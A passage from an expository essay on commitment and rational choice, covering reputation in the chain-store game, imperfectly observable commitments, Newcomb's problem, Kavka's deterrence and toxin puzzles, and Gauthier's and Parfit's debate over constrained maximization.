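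One solution is a law that takes the choice away. Another, which Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985, is to hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a banker who gives unemployment a weight of 2 instead of 8 will choose 1% inflation, and the loss by society's own measure falls from 48 to 40.5. As with Schelling's delegated agent, society does better because the person in charge has different preferences.

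### Reputation

A chain store with no contract to sign can use neither solution. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found that it may not need a contract. They assumed that competitors see a small chance that the store prefers fighting to sharing the market, or that it can only fight.

With Selten's payoffs, the last competitor gets 2 from entering if the store shares, 0 if it fights, and 1 from staying out, so she stays out if she thinks the chance of a tough store is above 1/2. Let p be that chance when the nineteenth competitor decides. If an ordinary store always shared in the nineteenth town, a fight there would convince the last competitor that the store was tough, and it would be worth fighting to fool her. If it always fought, she would learn nothing from a fight. When p is below 1/2, the ordinary store in equilibrium fights just often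 enough that a competitor who sees a fight puts the chance of toughness at exactly 1/2. The total chance of a fight, counting both kinds of store, is then 2p. The nineteenth competitor stays out if 2p is above 1/2, or p is above 1/4.

The threshold halves again with each earlier town. If competitors initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is tough, the first eleven stay out, because with ten towns left the threshold is only 1/1,024. An ordinary store can then expect 5 from each of those eleven towns and an average of 2 from each of the other nine, for a total of 73, compared with 40 if competitors had no doubt that it was ordinary.

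The four economists jointly applied the same idea to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the situation of Hume's farmers when both know which harvest will be the last. Suppose each farmer thinks there is a small chance that the other will help whenever he was helped the time before. A farmer who refused to help would reveal that he is not of this kind and end the exchange early. In equilibrium, the number of harvests at which either refuses to help has an upper limit that depends on the size of that chance but not on the total number of harvests. If there are enough harvests, they therefore help each other at nearly all of them.

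In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine obtained a more general result with a simpler argument. If the chain store always fights, each fight at least doubles the probability that it is tough, because a competitor enters only if she thinks a fight is no more likely than sharing. Starting from one in a thousand, nine fights bring that probability above 1/2, and after that nobody enters. With 1,000 towns, the chain store can therefore be sure of at least 991 × 5 = 4,955 in every equilibrium, compared with 2,000 from sharing every time. More generally, a patient player facing a long series of opponents can get nearly as much from a reputation as from a public commitment, provided the opponents give some probability to the committed type.

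Like Hume's penalty, though, reputation gives people no reason to keep secret promises, or to keep any promise if they will never need to be trusted again. It also never requires a player to act against their interests. An ordinary chain store fights because fighting is profitable at that moment, given what later competitors will think. Reputation therefore only reduces the number of cases in which standard theory conflicts with successful promising.

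Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, agrees that real competitors usually have such doubts, but objects that Selten's puzzle concerned players who have none. Trockel instead changes the order of moves. Before each competitor decides whether to enter, the chain store writes down how it will respond to entry and puts the plan in a drawer where the competitor can't see it. Trockel argues that this is the same decision problem, since the plan has an effect only if she enters. In the new game, it can be rational for her to stay out because she believes the plan is to fight. After seven fights, the eighth competitor can reasonably conclude that the store is following such plans, without thinking it irrational. If nine competitors in a row then stay out, the store has earned 45, already more than 40. But fixing the plan in advance removes the store's chance to reconsider after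 entry, and that chance is why the threat was not credible in the original game.

Reputation models also take the tough type for granted. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a store might be tough because it had committed in advance, for example by hiring managers under contracts that reward fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a store that could commit this way would choose to. They assumed that competitors see the commitment with a small chance of error, and found that the store would not commit to fight anywhere.

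In the last town where the committed store plans to fight, an ordinary store will share, because fighting there can't deter anyone later. The ordinary store has imitated the committed one exactly until then, so the competitor has learned nothing about which kind she faces. Her initial suspicion that the store is committed is too weak to keep her out, so she enters. The committed store would then have done better to plan on sharing in that town. The same reasoning rules out every plan that includes a fight, so all 20 competitors enter.

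### Commitments that others see imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even in a game with only two moves, a small chance of error can remove the entire benefit of moving first. In the following game, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader chooses C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

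If they move at the same time, C dominates S for the leader (6 against 5, and 4 against 3). The follower's best reply to C is C, so each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, she matches it, so the leader chooses S and earns 5.

If the follower sees a signal that is right 99% of the time, there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to choose S. In such an equilibrium the follower would know that he chooses S, so she would treat a signal of C as an error and still answer with S. But then the leader could switch to C and get 6. If instead the leader is certain to choose C, the follower answers C whatever the signal, and he has no reason to change. This is the only equilibrium without randomizing, and it gives the leader 4. The same argument holds if the signal is right 99.9999% of the time.

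van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. For the game above, Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computes three equilibria at 99% accuracy. In one of them the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be a true report or an error, so the follower is willing to answer it either way. She answers it with S about 49% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent between S and C. The leader earns about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists whenever the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time. (In the third equilibrium the leader chooses S only 1% of the time and earns about 4.01.) Güth, Kirchsteiger and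 Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reach a related result for games with more players: outside special cases, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise survives approximately when the noise is small.

The follower has a reason to heed the signal because the leader sometimes plays C. The hitchhiker example has the same structure if the traveller can secretly choose whether to bind himself to pay, and the driver reads his face with 99% accuracy. If every traveller bound himself, drivers would have no reason to look at faces, and an unbound traveller would get a free ride. With the payoffs used earlier, in one equilibrium the traveller binds himself with probability 11/12, and the driver still picks up 99.9% of those who look dishonest. Nearly everyone gets home, and about one in twelve doesn't pay.

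Theorists disagree about whether to expect the mixed equilibrium. Adolph and Wolfstetter point out that in Bagwell's equilibrium each player would lose by deviating, while in the mixed one the leader would lose nothing by always choosing C, and standard ways of selecting among equilibria tend to favour the first kind. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a selection theory that favours the mixed equilibrium close to Stackelberg's. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage* (2001), Schlag and Oechssler studied a wide range of models in which players learn or evolve, and found that almost all allow the outcome without a first-mover advantage.

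Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure as his. Each student played five rounds, never against the same opponent twice, and 20 leaders took part at each level of noise. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 did in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. The leaders moved away from the prediction as they gained experience. At the lower noise level, followers played the best reply to the signal, taken at face value, in 88 of 100 cases.

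These followers looked at the signal and mostly believed it, rather than reasoning that the leader's choice was predictable and the signal therefore worthless. This made committing worthwhile for the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* contains a parallel finding for followers who must pay a small cost to observe the leader. Fully rational followers can work out what the leader will do, so they don't pay to look, and the benefit of commitment disappears. It returns when the model allows followers to make mistakes.

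## Newcomb's problem, deterrence and the toxin puzzle, 1969–1984

In Stackelberg's and Schelling's cases, a player gains by visibly committing to a later choice. Philosophers came to the same subject through cases in which someone predicts an agent's choice, or detects the agent's intention, and pays out before the agent chooses.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best known of these cases. Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, heard about it in 1963 and published the first paper on it in 1969. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) says that a mutual friend told Nozick about it at a cocktail party, and that the *Journal of Philosophy* called the result "Newcombmania".

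A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices puts two boxes in front of you. Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only box 2, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes. You can take box 2 alone or take both.

| | Million in box 2 | Box 2 empty |
|---|---|---|
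| Take box 2 only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In 1974 Nozick restated the two main arguments in a letter that makes up most of Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so dominates, since it pays $1,000 more whether or not box 2 is empty, and nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes. The argument for taking only box 2 is that people who do so almost always become millionaires, while people who take both almost always find box 2 empty.

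The expected utility formula given earlier doesn't settle whether the probability of a state should depend on the act. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the probability of each state given that you do the act:

$$V(A)=\sum_{j} p(S_j \mid A)\,u(O_j)$$

This ranks acts by how good the news would be that you had done them. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by what you can expect them to cause. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the version that Allan Gibbard and William Harper presented in 1978, which uses the probability that an outcome would follow if you did the act:

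$$U(A)=\sum_{i} p(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O_i)\,u(O_i)$$

The expression $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O_i$ means "if I were to do A, then Oᵢ would happen".

Let r be the probability that the being predicts correctly, whichever choice you make. By the evidential formula,

$$V(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,r$$

$$V(\text{both}) = 1{,}000\,r + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-r) = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,r$$

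Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy, r, is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both.

For the causal formula, let m be your probability that the million is in box 2. Your choice can't affect whether the million is there, so taking only box 2 is worth 1,000,000m and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 however accurate the predictor is.

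Nozick noticed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people disagree about what it is. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four denied that such a predictor could exist, and five recommended cheating. Professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey leaned slightly the other way, with 39.0% favouring both boxes and 31.2% favouring one.

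Nozick defended taking both boxes, using a medical example. A man doesn't know which of two men was his father. One of them died young from an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The son would slightly prefer an academic career to playing professional baseball. But becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball to make an early death less likely. Nozick expected everyone to find this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the son's career can't change who his father was. The evidence an act gives about a state of the world is therefore no reason to do the act unless the act also influences that state.

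Defenders of EDT can answer that the gene would have to work through the son's inclinations. If he already knows that he feels drawn to scholarship, he learns nothing more about his father from the decision, and EDT lets him study. This answer is harder to give for Newcomb's problem, in which the being predicts the final choice and not just an inclination. Nozick also acknowledged that anyone who offers a clear case as a parallel to a difficult one, as he had, still has to explain why the difficult one is less clear.

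If the being has not yet made its prediction, the two theories both advise doing whatever will make it expect you to take one box, since raising the chance of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point is worth more than 1,000. Some of the magazine's readers planned to do this and then switch to both boxes at the last minute. Nozick replied that they were underestimating the predictor.

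Under both theories, the hitchhiker also shouldn't pay once he has reached town. EDT differs from CDT only while a choice is evidence about something the chooser doesn't yet know. The hitchhiker in town knows that the driver rescued him, so the probability of the rescue is 1 whether he pays or not, and paying only loses him 1,000. (The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent.) Replacing CDT with EDT would therefore make some people rich in the standard Newcomb's problem, but it wouldn't get them rescued from the desert.

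### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With a 99% accurate predictor, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000. Everyone can work this out beforehand, so it seems odd to call taking both boxes rational when people who do it regularly end up so much poorer.

Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to get the million, because it was not there when they chose. Whether box 2 is full or empty, people who take both boxes leave with more than people who take only box 2. One-boxers are richer on average because nearly all of them find box 2 full, while nearly all two-boxers find it empty.

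Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept the general moral that, whatever rationality is, a good enough predictor could ensure that irrational people are the rich ones. Two-boxers would like the answer to be yes, but Lewis found that the obvious argument for it fails. A predictor might announce that he will leave the million for anyone he expects to choose irrationally by the standard of EDT. By that standard, taking one box is better exactly when it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001.

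- If taking one box is the irrational choice, the predictor rewards it. It is then excellent evidence of a million, which makes it the rational choice.
- If taking both is the irrational choice, the predictor rewards that, and taking both becomes the rational choice.
- If neither is irrational, there is never a million. Taking both is then better by 1,000, so they were not equally good after all.

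Every case ends in contradiction, so there can be no such predictor. Followers of EDT may be unlucky, but when they choose they can never be sure that the option that is irrational by their own theory will pay more. Two-boxers can be sure of this, and Lewis conceded that they "knew what to expect". He called the result a standoff because two-boxers can consistently deny that their poverty proves anything, while one-boxers can consistently say that it proves a great deal. *Richness and rationality*, a later article on the same argument, also defends the view that it doesn't settle the dispute.

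In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius tried to turn the taunt against EDT. In his example, the Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win her bet. If she will win, she would rather win 2 than 1, and if she will lose, she would rather lose 1 than 2, so by EDT she bets on the Red Sox every time. She loses an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70 a game, whereas betting on the Yankees every time would have earned her 0.70 a game on average.

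A defender of EDT can answer that this average mixes two situations. When Mary hears that she will win, a bet on the Red Sox pays more than a bet on the Yankees, and when she hears that she will lose, it costs less. But two-boxers defend themselves the same way, by sorting people according to what was in box 2. It is hard to accept the sorting in one case and refuse it in the other without first taking a view on what makes a choice rational.

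Ian Wells argued in 2019 that the original taunt fails because one-boxers and two-boxers don't get equal opportunities. He constructed a new problem in which, he claimed, the taunt succeeds against EDT. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, turns the dispute into a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. In an earlier draft, Erica says that riches are evidence of rationality if one faces the same choice repeatedly and always chooses the same way. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. She ends up with a new causal theory, on which the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. By a simple version of this measure, a one-boxer who finds 1,000,000 in the box has created none of it and has left 1,000 behind.

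Two-boxers can defend the act well by measuring how much wealth it creates, but the taunt also raises the question of which decision procedure it is better to have. Someone who will later face the predictor does better to be a one-boxer, and a two-boxer can agree. The two sides disagree about whether that bears on what to do once the boxes are full.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) attributes the lack of agreement to the story's fantastic elements. Since EDT recommends one box at any accuracy above 0.5005, a predictor could set up a genuine Newcomb problem today with ordinary statistics, using facts such as age, place of birth and grades. Neal argues that people in such a setting will see that they should take both boxes, because their choice plainly can't alter what the predictor has already recorded. These scenarios make the causal intuition more vivid, but a convinced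 one-boxer can still make the same taunt, because at 60% accuracy one-boxers would average 600,000 against 401,000 for two-boxers.

Neal treats near-perfect prediction differently. He argues that the only way to achieve it is to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that if consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated participant will be conscious and unable to tell that it is simulated. You may then be the simulation, in which case your choice does cause the predictor to fill or not fill the box. Suppose you give this a probability of one half and care only about the money the real participant gets. Choosing one box brings an expected 500,000, and choosing both brings an expected 500 from the extra $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one box. (If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, choosing at random may be best.)

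This argument depends on a disputed theory of consciousness and a predictor that nobody can build. It is also little help with the hitchhiker case, because the driver reads faces and doesn't simulate anybody.

### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Like the being in Newcomb's problem, an enemy deciding whether to attack responds to what it expects the other side to do, and it may look for signs of what the defender intends. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considers a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. The country can't rely on bluffing, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. But it knows that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people.

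Suppose that an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 100. If the defender does not intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 50%, and the expected harm is 50 units. If the defender does intend to retaliate, the chance falls to 2%, and the expected harm is 0.02 × 200 = 4 units. Forming the intention therefore reduces expected harm by 46 units, although carrying it out after an attack could only add 100 units of harm.

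Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend an act one knows would be wrong. This contradicts the principle, which most people take for granted, that such an intention is itself wrong. For example, we think a man whose murder plan fails only because the victim dies of a heart attack first is as bad as a murderer. According to Kavka, the principle is appealing because intentions usually matter only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also has what he calls autonomous effects, which don't depend on anyone performing the act. It changes what the enemy does, and when it works, there is never an occasion to retaliate.

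Kavka's argument assumes that when a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided the risk of doing something inherently evil is small. Strict Kantians can reject this assumption. *Devil's Bargains*, a discussion of Kavka's argument, adds that not every case of deterrence produces the paradox, since forming the intention may be wrong for other reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to work. Kavka accepts that bluffing is usually promising and that few real cases will fit his description.

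He next argues that a rational and morally good leader cannot form the intention to retaliate even when she ought to, a problem closer to the hitchhiker's. To be good, she must treat the moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, but if she does and is still disposed to retaliate, she isn't rational. Her goodness and rationality, rather than ignorance or weakness, keep her from doing the right thing. A vengeful leader who wants to punish the attackers whatever the consequences can form the intention.

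She could give control to someone vindictive or to a machine, much as Schelling's buyer delegates the bargaining. If she can't, Kavka argues, it may be right for her to corrupt herself, for instance by entering a re-education programme that she hopes will make her willing to retaliate. Thomas Nagel had argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because anyone justified in doing so would be keeping their integrity. Kavka answers that a person can act rightly in starting a process that later makes them worse. He responds to the objection that such attempts would probably fail by saying that she can bluff at the same time, and that with so much at stake even a small chance of success is worth having.

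According to Kavka, the problem arises because forming an intention completes one act and begins another. We can judge the intention by what forming it achieves or by what carrying it out would achieve. The two judgments normally agree, but they conflict for the leader, as they do for the hitchhiker. By Schelling's point about threats and promises, however, the leader will probably never have to decide whether to retaliate, while the hitchhiker has to decide whether to pay if his promise works.

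### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) removed the enemy and the threat to show that the difficulty also affects unconditional intentions. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

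At first this looks like easy money. You'd happily put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, and you don't even need to be ill. But if you plan to form the intention and change your mind in the morning, then you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. The contract also rules out every outside device. You may not hire a hypnotist, promise a friend that you will drink, or sign away your fortune to a political party you dislike in case you don't. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which come to this:

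1. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have won the money or not, whatever you do then.
2. You will therefore have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a substantial reason not to.
3. You know all this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something that you believe you will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
5. So you can't form the intention, and you can't win the money.

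The argument depends mostly on step 4. Kavka holds that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. If intending were just giving yourself an order, you could watch the clock and give the order at midnight. In his view, reasons for action constrain intention in the same way that evidence constrains belief. A reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese wouldn't enable you to believe it. People sometimes intend to do things for no reason, such as hum a tune, but usually they have no reason not to hum.

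The weaker principle that you can't intend to do what you know you won't do would also produce the puzzle. Parfit says much the same about the traveller in the desert. On this version, the puzzle depends on how well you know yourself. Someone who tends to stick to decisions, even pointless ones, might sincerely expect to drink the toxin and so collect the million. But someone certainly can't expect to drink it if they know that tomorrow they will do whatever is best from then on, as standard theory requires.

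EDT doesn't help here either. In Kavka's story, you look for evidence that earlier winners were the ones who drank, but you are the first person to receive the offer. Even good evidence would no longer give you a reason to drink by the afternoon, when you could check your bank balance to see whether you had won.

One suggested solution is to promise yourself that you will drink the toxin. Kavka mentions that this could work for "strange people who take pride in never releasing oneself from a promise to oneself". For people with that kind of pride, which most people don't have, breaking the promise would hurt more than a day's illness, so drinking would be the better option by ordinary standards.

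On a more ambitious version, forming the intention is already a promise to yourself, which obliges you to drink whether or not you take pride in it. Levy objects that the obligation can't be moral, because you made the promise for money and it concerns nobody else's welfare. At most it is a practical obligation, which rests on your own overall interest. But drinking no longer serves that interest, and not drinking spares you a day of pain, so the reason against drinking is stronger.

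Levy's argument that the obligation isn't moral may not convince people who believe in duties to oneself. Kavka's remark about release suggests a simpler difficulty. The person who receives a promise can release the promiser, and here they are the same person. By the afternoon you have the money and want to be released. A friend could refuse to release you, which is why the contract forbids making the promise to one. The puzzle also shows how little is left of a promise when no one else relies on the act. The driver loses petrol and time if the traveller breaks his word, but the billionaire agreed to pay for an intention, so he loses nothing he was owed if you pour the toxin away.

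Other philosophers have argued that drinking is rational because intending to drink was rational, so long as nothing unexpected has happened since. If so, step 2 is false and you can form the intention after all. Gauthier, who defends a view of this kind, compares whole courses of action and points out that intending and drinking beats never intending. Levy replies that the course as a whole may be worth adopting even though its last part is irrational. The million is a reason to have the intention, and drinking does nothing to earn it. (Michael Bratman, whose theory of plans gives them some authority over later choices, also tends to side with Kavka here.)

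### Rational irrationality and theories that tell us not to believe them

Levy and Kavka both accept that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Parfit defended this claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational, so that a robber's threats will not work on him. Parfit also extended the idea to theories that give people reasons to stop believing them.

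Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it requires everyone to cause themselves not to believe it. The self-interest theory would be self-effacing if people could become trustworthy only by giving it up and would be better off if they did.

Parfit denies that this counts against the theory. He imagines a Satan who knows which theory of rationality is true and makes sure that anyone who believes it does badly by that theory's own standards. Under the true theory, people would then have reason to believe a different one, but Satan's interference couldn't make the true theory false. Levy uses the same principle against a possible defence of Gauthier, which is that we should accept that drinking the toxin is rational because accepting this would win us the million. The money would be a reason to want the belief, but not evidence for it.

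The example works because Satan punishes a belief. Lewis's impossible predictor had to reward a choice for being irrational under EDT, and the reward changed which choice was irrational. A penalty for believing a theory needn't change which acts the theory recommends in other situations, so no contradiction follows.

Parfit's claim seems right as an answer to the act question. But a self-effacing theory implies that people should reason in some other way, which is already a large concession on the procedure question.

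Parfit's argument also assumes that a theory of rationality can be true or false independently of what happens to people who live by it. Beliefs about the moon are plainly true or false independently of their effects, but it is less clear that this holds for standards of practical reasoning, whose main purpose is to help people achieve their ends. Someone who thinks that only the results of following such a standard can justify it will not accept that those results are irrelevant. Gauthier came to defend keeping agreements on roughly these grounds, and Parfit (2001) was still trying to refute him in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, seventeen years after *Reasons and Persons*.

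## Gauthier's case for keeping agreements, 1986–2013

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) took up the Foole's question of whether it is rational for people to keep a fair agreement when breaking it would benefit them more, even if it was rational to make it. Parfit and Kavka thought that a disposition could be worth having even though the acts it led to were irrational. Gauthier argued that if the disposition to keep fair agreements is the best one to have, then keeping them is rational too. He wanted the argument to work even for people who care nothing for one another.

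### Constrained maximizers

A *straightforward maximizer*, in Gauthier's terms, always does what will bring her the most utility, as standard theory requires. A *constrained maximizer* will do her part in an arrangement that is fair and leaves everyone better off, as long as she expects to do better than if everyone acted separately. The last condition protects her from cheats, because she defects if she expects the other person to.

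MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealings with people who share it. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it.

The reason the disposition is advantageous is easiest to see if everyone is transparent. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who exploits the other gets 1, and the victim gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets u″, and if neither does, each gets u′, with 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other, cooperate and get u″. A straightforward maximizer gets u′ with everyone, since others can see his disposition and won't cooperate with him. A constrained maximizer also gets u′ when she meets him, so she never does worse than he does, and she does better whenever she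 meets someone like herself.

Parfit pointed out that it would be better still to look trustworthy and remain straightforwardly self-interested. Gauthier replied that people are *translucent*. Others can't read their dispositions perfectly but do better than guessing, so someone who plans to cheat will sometimes give himself away.

### How well people must read one another

Suppose that a share r of the population are constrained maximizers and that people meet at random. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate. If they fail to, both defect. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer wrongly trusts a straightforward one, who then exploits her. The expected payoffs are

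$$EU(\text{constrained}) = r[pu''+(1-p)u'] + (1-r)(1-q)u' = u' + rp(u''-u') - (1-r)qu'$$

$$EU(\text{straightforward}) = r[q+(1-q)u'] + (1-r)u' = u' + rq(1-u')$$

Constraint therefore pays when

$$rp(u''-u') > rq(1-u') + (1-r)qu'$$

The left side is what a constrained maximizer gains by cooperating with her own kind. On the right are the profit she gives up by not exploiting people and the amount she loses to those who exploit her. Dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives

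$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)u'}{r(u''-u')}$$

With u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, the right side is 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they have to cooperate with each other more than three times as often as they are exploited by a cheat. If only a tenth are, the ratio has to be above 11.

People who can't tell the two kinds apart never meet this condition. If they cooperate with everyone with the same probability s, then p = s² and q = s, so p/q = s, which is at most 1. The threshold is always above 1, because exploiting someone yields a higher payoff than cooperating with them. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on people being fairly good at judging which kind a stranger is, and whether they are is an empirical question.

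It also requires enough honest people. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 the ratio is 4, and constraint is the better strategy only if more than a third of the population are constrained maximizers. The same reasoning implies that a newcomer to a society with fewer should be a cheat.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, as when two constrained maximizers read each other differently and only one cooperates. This needn't hurt Gauthier's case. Suppose each recognizes the other 80% of the time, independently. They both cooperate in 64% of meetings, only one does in 32%, and neither does in 4%. With the payoffs above, they average 0.60. They would average only 0.55 if every failure of recognition made both defect, because an exploiter and her victim get a total of 1, while two defectors get a total of only 2/3.

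In a reply to Parfit published in 1997, Gauthier gave up the claim that people could not deceive one another. He suggested that being able to promise sincerely would still bring benefits that outweighed the losses from keeping promises one could have got away with breaking. Parfit asks what these benefits could be, if others would have accepted an insincere promise just as readily. Peace of mind and a good conscience are possible answers, but he thinks they are too weak to support the argument. His objection also follows from the formula, in which constraint has no advantage unless other people respond differently to those who have it.

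### Choosing a disposition while others choose theirs

The formula treats r as a fact about the world that the chooser doesn't affect. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel objects that Gauthier's chooser takes other people's dispositions as fixed, and asks what happens if they depend on his own.

Other people's *acts* do depend on an agent's disposition, and this can help Gauthier. Sobel describes a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which Row and Column are constrained maximizers and Level is a straightforward one. Row and Column cooperate, Level defects, and Row still gets 3. If Row were a straightforward maximizer, Column could expect only 1 from cooperating alone, so she would stop. Everyone would then defect and get 2. Row is therefore better off as a constrained maximizer, even though Level benefits without cooperating. Gauthier had claimed that cooperation would yield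 no benefits unless the cooperators excluded straightforward maximizers, and the example shows that this isn't always true.

The result is less favourable when everybody chooses a disposition at once. According to Franssen, Gauthier's argument fits only a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers who are not rational choosers. He finds that when two rational people meet, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. A simple version of the choice, with the payoffs above, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, shows part of the difficulty.

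| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| One is constrained | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.47 |
| One is straightforward | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Each person does best to match the other's disposition, whether that is constraint or straightforward maximization. Two rational people could therefore end up in either equilibrium, and each has reason to become trustworthy only if they expect the other to. Hodgson's utilitarians had similar difficulty getting started.

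Gauthier has a partial answer. Sobel suggests that Gauthier at one stage meant the choice of a disposition only as a heuristic device, in which case nobody has to believe that people actually choose their characters together. The formula then only compares how two kinds of people do in a given society. That comparison is sound, but its result varies between societies, and *Morals by Agreement* requires constraint to be the rational disposition for people in general.

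### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Parfit denies that acting on a disposition to constrain oneself must be rational, even where having it benefits the agent. He imagines two people on a desert island who can't hide their dispositions from each other. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other, who sensibly protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. By bad luck, the bomber then carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut. If acts are rational whenever they come from a disposition that it was rational to acquire, he should keep the coconut, even though he will die.

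Gauthier accepted this in 1986 ("We are unmoved") but later revised the principle. Parfit compares three versions of it.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Should he refuse the coconut? | Should people keep promises they could break secretly? |
|---|---|---|
| they acquired it because they reasonably expected it to improve their lives | Yes | Yes |
| they still have reason to believe that acquiring it improved their lives | Not in the original case, but yes if the disposition once saved his life | Yes, if being trustworthy has paid overall |
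| they have reason to believe that having it now is improving their lives | No | No |

The middle principle still gives strange results. If ignoring threats saved the man's life last year, it requires him to die rather than give up the coconut today, even if a rescue party has just landed and he would lose only the coconut by giving in. The last principle avoids this, but it no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps the hitchhiker at the roadside, but he would be better off without that trait for the few minutes he spends at the cash machine.

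Gauthier might reply that a really trustworthy person can't switch the disposition off. Parfit answers that people can also be unable to overcome a disastrous disposition, and that this inability wouldn't make it rational to die for a coconut.

The two also disagreed about Parfit's man who drugs himself to resist a robber. Gauthier thought the man's crazy behaviour was rational because it helped to convince the robber. Parfit changed the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which does no good. On Gauthier's view, the burning is still rational because it comes from a useful state. Gauthier said he and Parfit were both using "rational" as a technical term, but Parfit said he was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense.

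This is a good objection to the claim that *any* useful disposition makes the acts it produces rational, but it is less damaging to a narrower claim about ways of deliberating. The drugged man isn't weighing reasons when he burns his manuscripts, while a constrained maximizer weighs them and gives an earlier agreement some authority.

Gauthier defended nuclear deterrence with a different argument. He wrote that a country that adopts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts the policy requires. Lewis agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denied that it would be rational to retaliate. Parfit sides with Lewis, because the intention makes the policy work and the acts are unwelcome side effects of it. The hitchhiker's payment is likewise an unwelcome side effect of the intention to pay.

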